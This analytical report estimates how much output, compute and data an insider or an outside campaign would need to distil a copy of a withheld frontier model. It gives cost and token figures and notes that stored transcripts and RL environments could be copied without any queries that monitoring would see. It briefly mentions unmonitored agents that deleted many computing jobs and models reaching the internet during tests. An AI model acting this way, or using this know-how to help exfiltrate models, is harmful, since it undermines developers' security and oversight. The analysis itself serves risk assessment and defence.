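The overlap can still be too small to matter. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models with 10,000 number lists per dataset. The effect appeared only with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices, and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. A student whose teacher loved wolves named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training and 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues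 also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but they used the company's training service, whose methods aren't public.

Subliminal learning is thus an unreliable way to copy even a preference for an animal, and these experiments don't show that it can transfer a difficult skill. Starting from the same weights helps more dependably in on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen3-8B-Base at mathematics, then used the improved model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up with its teacher using 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning had taken. In a variation, the copy roughly matched the teacher after training on 5,120 attempts at a single problem.

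That result covers only the last stage of training. Thinking Machines considers it very difficult to distil the earlier and much larger stage, in which a model acquires general knowledge. Someone who could train the withheld model's base model would skip that stage. But they would need the base model's weights or the company's permission to train it, and ordinary query access includes neither.

### Outputs that already exist

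An insider may not need to query the model, because companies already hold large collections of its output. A saved agent session contains a real task, the files the model read, the commands it ran, and the errors it fixed. An outsider would have to invent such tasks and pay to run the model on them.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that such records are useful for training. To check its defences against distillation, the company trained base models on transcripts from production use. According to ai.rud.is, the models improved clearly less at coding and hacking when parts of the transcripts were summarised than when the text was left in full. The results for biology were mixed.

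Synthetic training data is even closer to what a copier needs, since a model generated it for training and engineers may already have removed the bad answers. Records from reinforcement learning contain tasks, repeated attempts and a score for each attempt, so a student model can train on just the successes. If the copier also obtains the programs that score the attempts, it can train the student with the same reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and the student could improve beyond what it would learn by imitation. Anthropic reports that outside campaigns try to obtain similar material, either by collecting good responses or by generating tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

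Stored outputs may matter more than new queries. Someone who copies a folder of saved outputs sends no requests to the model, so a company that monitors only queries would miss the theft. Monitoring can also add to the problem, because the transcripts it saves need protecting too.

Stored outputs have drawbacks as training data for a copy. Many sessions are trivial or full of code that makes sense only inside the company, and some come from older, weaker models. A saved session may also leave out the reasoning. Ordinary engineers can usually open shared code, but companies may restrict reinforcement-learning records to the teams that train models. Public documents don't show how many people can read either.

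### What insiders lack

Anthropic describes outside campaigns that spread similar requests across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Each account attracts little attention, and the organisers can replace any that the company bans. An employee usually has one account in their own name, and using a colleague's account adds another way to get caught. But companies don't always know who did what. Anthropic discovered one employee's unmonitored agents only after an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs.

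Employees also risk more than customers do. A customer who breaks the terms of service may lose only an account, and a company abroad can be hard to sue. An employee could lose their job and face a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or possibly prosecution for stealing trade secrets. The legal case would probably be clearer against someone who took training data or reinforcement-learning tasks than against someone who saved the model's answers to their own questions.

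Finally, the insider must pay for training outside the company, though a small student can cost little to train. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team, whose on-policy distillation of an 8-billion-weight model took 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $3,600 compared with about $36,000, excluding an earlier stage of training whose cost the team didn't report. One person could pay for that, and it might be enough to copy a narrow skill. A near-copy of a leading model would need a far larger student, and probably an organisation to train it. Involving an organisation would let more people know about the plan and leave messages and payments that investigators can trace.

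## How much output would it take to copy a withheld model?

Known collections of teacher output range from 1,000 worked solutions to more than 150 million exchanges. The smallest comes from an academic experiment on mathematical reasoning. Anthropic attributes the largest to Alibaba, which was trying to improve a family of general-purpose models. Nobody has published a figure for a withheld model, so any estimate has to start from figures for public models.

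### What outside campaigns collected

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which mainly wanted reasoning and graded answers. It attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, covering tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision, and over 13 million to MiniMax, nearly all aimed at agentic coding and tool use.

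The counts were much higher by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns. The figures below are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
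| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

In July, DeepSeek generated about as many exchanges every four hours as Anthropic had attributed to it in its entire February report. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. All of these campaigns targeted models that anyone could sign up to use, and Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

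The US government's figures are vaguer. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. At least one of the agencies' lists can't be right. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out.

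On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign that included 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days in July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the disclosure included no technical evidence for linking the core of the campaign to Moonshot.

### What the accused companies reply

Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, told reporters on 21 July that Kimi K3, released four days earlier, owed its performance to original architecture and was not a distilled replica of another company's model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports his denial and says that one of K3's critics, Dean Ball of OpenAI, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance. Other researchers doubted the American claims about K3 for lack of evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen,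 2026).

The Chinese government responded to the three agencies on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique.

These replies leave the quantities open. A model can be trained on a lot of Claude's output without being a replica of Claude, and Huang's denial covers only replication. The three agencies say Moonshot used significant data from Fable 5 to train K3. Only 38 days passed between the two releases, so any such data probably went into the last stage of K3's training.

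Anthropic's counts have weaknesses too. They come from its own servers, which outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Server records are good evidence of how many requests arrived, but weaker evidence of who was behind them and what that person did with the answers.

Even if every count is correct, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how many examples a student model needs. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of them. Over ten days in June, Zhipu sent Claude more than 3 million requests, most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Other requests were for grading answers or writing test problems. A company with cheap access also has little reason to stop when it has enough. Anthropic says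 its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

The companies may also hold more output than Anthropic counted. Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects, and it says that another company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors.

### The size of published training sets

Researchers who publish their training sets have needed far less output. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace and answer from one of Google's Gemini models. The trained model was much better at competition mathematics. The researchers chose the questions from a pool of about 59,000 for their difficulty, variety and quality, and training on the whole pool brought no substantial further gain.

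DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller open models in 2025. About 600,000 involved reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions. Later that year the OpenThoughts project, which builds open training data, released 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 were in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science.

Example counts are hard to compare because one example may be a two-line answer and another an hour of an agent's work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares tokens instead in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. It also cites an estimate by the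 research group Epoch AI that the dataset DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens, which is 8,000 for each of the 800,000 examples.

CNAS's own figures don't support its conclusion that the extracted tokens, even divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's set by orders of magnitude. An equal division would give each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set, and the actual division was very unequal. At Lambert's lengths per exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 122 billion to 325 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's 150,000 come to 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion, less than R1's set.

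### Anthropic's test for a successful attack

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic set a threshold for a successful distillation attack. According to ai.rud.is, the attacker must obtain roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, and training on them must bring a real improvement on tests of agents in coding, hacking and biology, the areas Anthropic considers high-risk.

This defines success, and doesn't mean that any 10,000 transcripts would be enough. An attacker who collected 50,000 trivial conversations would meet the first condition but not the second. An attacker who used 5,000 transcripts to make a student model much better at hacking would fail the first condition, although a company should worry more about this attacker.

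A threshold of 10,000 is small compared with what a developer holds. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests, it searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts, about 48,000 times that threshold.

The threshold is also larger than it looks next to the campaign counts, because one transcript can contain many exchanges. Anthropic gives the same figure for Xiaomi's requests and its exchanges, so it seems to count each request as an exchange. An agent that takes 40 steps sends at least 40 requests, so 10,000 transcripts of that length would contain at least 400,000 exchanges, about as many as the whole Xiaomi campaign.

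### Why one skill takes less output than broad ability

A student needs few examples of a skill if it already has most of what the skill requires. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that this is why 1,000 examples improved their student so much. They argue that its earlier training had included a lot of reasoning, and that the new examples mainly activated an ability it already had. A student with no earlier training in algebra would have gained little from the same 1,000 examples.

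Broad ability takes more because the examples have to cover more ground. Suppose that a student needs n good examples of a skill, and that the skill comes up in a fraction f of the teacher's transcripts. Someone who asks the teacher for that skill directly needs about n transcripts. Someone who saves whatever the teacher happens to produce needs

N = n / f

If n is 1,000 and one transcript in 100 involves finding flaws in software, N is 100,000. A copier who wants 100 separate skills, each needing 1,000 examples, also needs 100,000 transcripts if they ask for each skill directly. A copier who saves ordinary work instead must keep saving until even the rarest skill has 1,000 examples. If that skill comes up in one transcript in 10,000, N is 10 million, which is the scale of the larger outside campaigns.

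The formula treats skills as separate, but they overlap. Anthropic reports that a student distilled from a leading model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because the teacher's general reasoning carries over. If so, someone could copy part of a withheld model's hacking ability from transcripts of ordinary programming, and a company that guarded only the transcripts about hacking would not prevent this.

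The choice of subject still matters to the people who run these campaigns. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu set out to collect hacking skills in particular, using problems its researchers had made from public records of software flaws. According to Anthropic, it tried Fable first and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to another American company's best model and used the older Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the answers.

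More data also brings diminishing gains. Thinking Machines extrapolated that its small student would need five times as many problems, about two million, to go from 60% to 70% on a mathematics competition. If each further ten points also took five times as many, reaching 80% would take ten million. This covers only one student and one subject, but it suggests that closing the last part of the gap with the teacher takes the most data.

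None of these collections is big enough to give a student its general knowledge. In the interview that 李 reports, Huang said a new training method let Moonshot get as much from 20 trillion tokens as it would otherwise get from 40 trillion. Lambert's highest estimate for all three February campaigns together is 2% of 20 trillion. The copier therefore has to start with a student that already has broad knowledge. Such a student is not hard to find, since several companies publish the weights of strong models.

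Starting with a strong student model could reduce the output needed to copy a withheld model. If the withheld model is only a few months ahead of the best public ones, a strong student already has most of its ability, and the copier needs examples only of the rest. But the rest is likely to be the hardest part, such as research tasks that take an agent many hours. Each example would then be long, and the student might fail to learn from it at all. There are no published experiments on a gap of this kind.

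No one can easily work out the effect of distillation from the finished models, either. CNAS explains that measuring it would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing American and Chinese models doesn't isolate the effect, because a company that had concentrated on coding would show the same strengths as one that had distilled them. CNAS thinks that firms in such a competitive market wouldn't run these campaigns unless they were worthwhile. That is a fair reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show how many exchanges would have been enough.

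### From a researcher's spending to tokens

OpenAI's figure of $2,400 of AI a day for its median researcher gives a rough idea of how long an insider would need. The calculation requires two assumptions. One is that 30% of the money pays for text the model writes, with the rest paying for text it reads. The other is a price of $30 per million output tokens. One researcher then generates

$2,400 × 0.30 ÷ $30 per million = 24 million output tokens a day

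Ten thousand transcripts with 20,000 output tokens each come to 200 million tokens, or about eight days of such use. At these prices they would cost $20,000, including the text the model reads, and the company would pay for it. A set the size of s1's, at 8,000 tokens an example, would take a third of a day. The 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI gives for the R1 set would take about 270 researcher-days. MiniMax's campaign had 13 million exchanges. Assuming 2,000 output tokens each, that many exchanges would produce 26 billion tokens, which would take about 1,080 researcher-days and cost $2.6 million.

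The 30% needs explaining because an agent's model reads far more than it writes. At every step, the agent sends the model the whole session so far. For example, a 40-step session might begin with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files. If the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500 at each step, the model writes 20,000 tokens in total and reads 1.96 million, counting a token each time it is read.

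Suppose new text costs $5 per million tokens to read. Developers commonly give a large discount on text the model has just read, so suppose repeated text costs a tenth as much. Reading then costs $1.38 for the session and writing costs $0.60, so writing makes up 30% of the bill. Without the discount, reading would cost $9.80 and writing's share would fall to 6%.

OpenAI's August figures allow a rough check. On the same assumptions, the median of $600 a day buys about 6 million output tokens. Spread over the 25 hours of agent work per human workday, that is about 67 tokens a second. This is a believable speed for a large model, although agents also spend some of that time waiting for their tools. The check combines a median with an average, so it can rule out only large errors.

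The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Output tokens a day | Days for 200 million tokens | Days for 26 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 million | 8 | 1,080 |
| Output is 6% of spending | 4.8 million | 42 | 5,420 |
| Output costs $60 per million tokens | 12 million | 17 | 2,170 |
| Two-thirds of output is hidden reasoning | 8 million | 25 | 3,250 |
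| The researcher spends $23,000 a day | 230 million | 1 | 113 |

The row on hidden reasoning accounts for the part of the spending that buys tokens an insider couldn't save, because developers usually charge for reasoning as output even when the user sees only a summary. If the first three changes applied together, a median researcher would get 0.8 million usable tokens a day, and 10,000 transcripts would take 250 days. The last row uses the spending of OpenAI's heaviest users, who could generate enough tokens for 10,000 transcripts in a day.

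The larger total depends even more on the length of an exchange. This estimate assumes 2,000 tokens, far fewer than Lambert's 9,000 to 25,000, but his figures may include text that Claude read. In the 40-step session above, the model reads 49,000 tokens and writes 500 in an average request. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would equal about 270 researcher-days of output at 500 output tokens each, or about 13,500 researcher-days at 25,000 tokens each.

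Eight days is therefore an estimate of output volume, not of the time it takes to make a copy. The researcher's agents write the 24 million tokens a day while doing the researcher's job. An insider who saved them would get examples of whatever that job involved, perhaps weeks of repairs to the same training code. Many would be failures or near-duplicates. If only one transcript in five were worth keeping, eight days would become about six weeks. An insider who wanted examples of particular skills would have to request them, which would mean either doubling their usual spending for eight days or neglecting their own work.

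Even with these corrections, a narrow collection of outputs is no larger than what one employee normally uses in a few weeks or months. On the busiest day of Alibaba's campaign, each account averaged about 860 exchanges. A researcher whose agents wrote 24 million tokens a day, at 500 tokens a step, would send 48,000 requests daily from one account.

A single median researcher would need more than four years of working days to build a collection on the scale of MiniMax's. Fifty could do it in about a month, but someone would have to recruit all fifty. On the same assumptions, a company with 1,000 such researchers produces about 26 billion output tokens every working day, so the material may already exist in storage.

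The Next Web reports that contractors produced 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's feedback platforms, close to the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba in the biggest campaign. The average contractor accounted for only about 2,700 of them. No single contractor could have requested that many, but anyone with access to the company's stored exchanges could have copied them all.

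## How close to the original could the copy come?

A student's final score doesn't show how much it learned from its teacher, because it may have scored almost as well before training. The share of the gap closed corrects for this:

G = (S₁ − S₀) / (T − S₀)

Here S₀ is the student's score before distillation, S₁ is its score afterwards, and T is the teacher's score on the same test. If a student rises from 40 to 70 and the teacher scores 80, the student has gained 30 of a possible 40 points, so G is 75%. If the student had started at 60, the same final score would give a G of 50%. G is negative if training makes the student worse. It is unreliable when the student's initial score is close to the teacher's. If the student starts at 78 and the teacher scores 80, two lucky answers on a 100-question test move G from 0 to 100%.

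A distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes this largely to good internal distillation from Opus. But Anthropic owned both models, and a copier working from saved text has much less information to work with.

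### Why scores can overstate closeness

A benchmark covers a small part of what a model can do, and a copier may have targeted that part when collecting outputs. Suppose a copy has closed 75% of the gap with the original on programming problems like those in its training data, and 10% on everything else. A programming benchmark would give 75%, which is accurate for that test but overstates how close the copy is overall.

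Public questions cause a similar problem, because they can end up in a model's training data and developers can tune a model to do well on them. Lambert thinks the way Chinese companies approach benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to American ones than they are. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or unpublished answers. The best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader on the old index and 12 points behind on the new one. Artificial Analysis also changed several of the tests, so nobody can tell how much of the wider gap came from keeping the questions private.

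Easy tests also hide differences, since two models that answer nearly everything correctly will look equal. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

Finally, short tests don't show how mistakes accumulate. A teacher that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and a student that does so 98% of the time look almost identical on single steps. On a task of 100 steps in which any mistake is fatal, the teacher succeeds 37% of the time and the student 13%. This example exaggerates the effect, because real agents can often recover from mistakes. But a student trained without on-policy distillation gets little practice with its own mistakes, and according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this weakness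 compounds over long agent sessions.

### Early copies of ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained student models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations users had posted online. Crowd workers compared the answers without knowing which model had written them, and rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

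On tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, training on this broad collection brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the students worse. The students did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a student did too 81% of the time after training, up from 13%, and nearly all of its answers sounded authoritative whether or not they were true.

Gudibande and colleagues also tried a narrower set of about 6,000 questions and answers that imitated Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31. Their scores give the following shares of the gap.

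| Student | Training data | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | Broad | 17 | 10 | −50% |
| 7 billion weights | Targeted | 17 | 22 | 36% |
| 13 billion weights | Broad | 20 | 15 | −45% |
| 13 billion weights | Targeted | 20 | 27 | 64% |

The targeted data closed up to two-thirds of the gap on one test, while the much larger broad collection widened it. Starting with a larger student helped more than adding broad data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from its original training, and that a modest amount of imitation mainly teaches it to use what it learned there. They acknowledged that they had used simple methods and that more advanced ones might do better.

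### What reasoning traces changed

ChatGPT's answers in 2023 contained conclusions and explanations, but not the long reasoning that later models write before they answer. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made its reasoning public. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning traces by plain fine-tuning, the same basic method that had given disappointing results in 2023. The s1 experiment, also published in January 2025, needed only 1,000 traces.

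The traces don't account for all of the improvement, since the students of 2025 had also seen far more mathematics and code in their original training than those of 2023. Gudibande and colleagues' explanation may therefore still be right, and the s1 researchers said something similar about their own student. Students now have more ability to bring out, and worked solutions do this better than polished answers.

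In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert (writing as natolambert) argues that a model's outputs would be very hard to train on without its reasoning tokens. If he is right, an employee who sees only summaries of a withheld model's reasoning is at a serious disadvantage, at least for mathematics and similar problems. The disadvantage is probably smaller for agent work, because a saved session records the model's actions even without its reasoning.

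### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Apple researchers have made the most systematic study of how a student's performance depends on its teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained many pairs of models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities from the very start of their training. Busbridge and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss on ordinary web text to within about 1%. Its structure is

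L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens used for distillation. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants. The factor g depends on how strong the teacher is compared with what the student could have learned from ordinary text.

If both N and D are enormous, the last term vanishes and the student matches the teacher. But if the student is small, A/N^α remains however many tokens the copier collects, so more output can't fully make up for the student's size. The factor g also grows as the teacher improves. Beyond some point, this growth outweighs the benefit of the teacher's lower loss, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap.

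They also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student has enough data and computing power. Distillation saves resources when a teacher already exists, but by this measure it doesn't make a student of a given size better than ordinary training could.

These experiments cover the first stage of training rather than the last, use models that are tiny by current standards, and rely on the teacher's probabilities, which a copier with only text doesn't have. Loss on web text is also a poor measure of whether a model can find flaws in software. The exact constants therefore don't apply to copying a withheld model, but other research has found the same kind of limit in later training. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes small students that learn more from the short reasoning of a weaker teacher than from the elaborate reasoning of a leading one.

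In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (June 2026), Yang, Tao and colleagues measured this on agent tasks. They turned questions from Stack Overflow, a programming site, into automatically checked tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Four teachers attempted the tasks with the same tools, and the researchers kept 8,100 successful sessions from each, all on tasks that every teacher had solved. They trained Qwen3 students on each set and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work.

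The table shows the results for the student with 32 billion weights. The researchers described 24.3% as a sevenfold improvement, which implies that the student scored about 3.5% before training.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 15.5% | 18% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 17.2% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 20.6% | 48% |

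Opus was the best of the teacher models, but its student scored lowest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the teachers worked. Opus usually finished in about four turns, while DeepSeek-V3.2 took seven and repeatedly checked files before and after changing them. When the researchers excluded these checks from training, the DeepSeek student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. A student trained on 2,500 failed DeepSeek sessions scored 16.1%, slightly better than the one trained on 8,100 successful Opus sessions.

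A very capable model may skip steps that a weaker student model needs to learn from, which could make a withheld model harder to copy. Even the best student in the study, trained on 15,300 sessions, reached 24.3%, about 45 points below Opus.

But Yang and colleagues kept only tasks that all four teachers could solve. This removed the tasks that only the strongest teacher could do, which are the reason to copy a withheld model. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't teach a student to do something it never manages itself. The student was also far weaker than today's best open models, which might learn more easily from a terse expert model. The study does suggest that a public model may teach ordinary programming just as well as a withheld one, so nobody needs to steal from a withheld model for that purpose.

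### What the outputs don't supply

The copier needs a strong base model, and can now download one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a proprietary model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only publicly available proprietary models and notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private, so a withheld model is probably further ahead.

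Training such a student on the collected outputs is cheap. Busbridge and colleagues give the usual rule that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Many large models use only some of their weights for any given token, and only these active weights count. For a student with 32 billion active weights and 26 billion tokens, the size of collection estimated earlier for a campaign like MiniMax's, the total is

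6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (26 × 10⁹) ≈ 5 × 10²¹ operations

A GPU, the kind of processor used for AI, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The training would then take about 3,500 GPU-hours and cost about $7,000 at $2 an hour.

This estimate is too low for agent sessions, because the student must also process the text the teacher read. In the 40-step session described earlier, the teacher wrote 20,000 of the transcript's 90,000 tokens. Processing the whole transcript would take 4.5 times as much computing, or about 15,600 GPU-hours and $31,000. Large students also need many processors at once. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Artificial Analysis. At one byte per weight, holding them in memory would take 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and training would take several times more. Someone without a company behind them would have to use a smaller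 student or rent a cluster.

The later stages take more computing. Developers follow this supervised training with reinforcement learning, and combining the two works better than either alone. Lambert points out that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts, and that another model's text can't replace them. Suppose a student makes 64 attempts at each of 20,000 tasks and writes 50,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to 64 billion tokens, more than twice the collection above, and generating text is much less efficient than training on it.

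Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which combine a task, the software in which the student attempts it, and a program that judges success. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that these are the real bottleneck. The environments must be varied, judge accurately, and prevent the student from earning rewards without doing the task. In the post's account, distilled data gets a model started, and reinforcement learning then produces the large gains.

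An insider may be better placed to make a close copy than an outside campaign. Lambert says that supervised training datasets have contained about a million prompts, and that good prompts are now often the hardest part to get, especially ones with environments built around them. An AI company stores both the prompts and the environments, and an insider who took them along with the model's outputs would lack little except the base model and the computing power.

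### How much does distillation explain Chinese models?

Chinese developers offer the closest thing to a real test of how far distillation can take a student model. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of these companies' campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of their development rather than a supplement. The agencies say it greatly shortens development and reduces its cost. They consider DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company took from American models.

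An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek denied relying on it for R1. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which show that distillation is now common in Chinese industry, often to put selected skills into small models that are cheap to run. These documents are good evidence of how widespread distillation is, but they don't establish how much it contributed to the leading models.

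The scale of the campaigns doesn't show how close a copy could come either, since many of the exchanges served other purposes. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which calls for sanctions on the companies, says that the benefit of any given campaign is hard to measure from outside.

In February, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the two larger campaigns, mostly MiniMax's, could meaningfully improve a model's later training. He compared them with the supervised training set for his team's open model, Olmo 3. That set held 20 billion tokens and could reasonably have been ten times larger. Overall, he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities. He has since argued that its contribution is shrinking as reinforcement learning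 accounts for more of a model's final performance.

He also disagrees with the American agencies about Kimi K3. He thinks Claude Fable 5 likely had no impact on it, because K3 came out so soon afterward. The agencies may have evidence they haven't published, but data added in the 38 days between the two releases could hardly account for most of what K3 can do.

DeepSeek's research supports the sceptics. As the Zyphra researcher points out, DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a version trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. It was less efficient and a little odd, but it learned to reason. So a company with a good base model doesn't need a teacher model to train one that reasons. The experiment doesn't show that DeepSeek avoided distillation elsewhere, and the base model could have picked up AI-written text from the web.

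Nobody in this dispute is neutral. American companies and officials want tighter controls on Chinese rivals, Lambert builds open models, and Zyphra distils other companies' models itself. Forecasts of what would happen without distillation also differ. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies most and large technology groups least. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that distillation deserves particular attention among the advantages China draws from the United States, because it plausibly has a significant influence and is comparatively easy to fix.

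Lambert's account of where distillation helps seems the most convincing. He thinks it is most useful when a developer enters a field in which others are far ahead, such as research-level physics, because a few good examples from a leading model give the student model somewhere to start. If a withheld model can do something no public model can, it would be the only teacher for that skill, so its outputs might be more useful than the same number from a public model.

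### The gap on current tests

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how uneven the gap now is. Artificial Analysis published these scores in October, shortly before Moonshot released the weights.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 67% | 67% (Kimi itself) |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (research-level physics) | 45% | 72% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert knowledge and reasoning) | 37% | 68% |
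| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 34% | 63% |

A copier who started from this model would have nothing to gain from the other public models on the first test. On the last test, closing half the gap would raise the model's score to about 49%. These figures show that the more than 26 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot did not produce a near-copy of a leading model in every area, but they don't isolate what Moonshot gained from distillation.

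The gap has probably grown since. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the same index, gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points and twelfth place in December, against 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 suspects that American companies are pulling ahead again partly because they use AI to improve AI. The 18-point deficit is compatible with Raschka's smaller-sounding 93 days if the leading models improve quickly. Raschka also uses a different index.

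### Who could make a near-copy

An insider acting alone, or a small criminal group that has recruited one, could probably copy part of one skill. They could afford the training, but they would need some way to test the result. In the experiments above, students trained on targeted data closed 18% to 64% of the gap, and those students were weaker than the ones available now. Nobody has published a figure for a strong student learning from a withheld model, so the true share could be well outside that range. A partial copy could still be dangerous if the skill were hacking.

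Only an organisation that already builds large models, or a government that can call on one, could realistically make a near-copy across most of a withheld model's abilities. The organisation would need a strong base model, thousands of processors, its own training environments, and staff who know how to combine them. Those with the least computing power have the most to gain. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* observes that many of the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most computing power, and considers replication as a way for companies with less to keep up. A leading American competitor could make better use of the outputs than anyone else, but it needs them less and has more to lose from a lawsuit.

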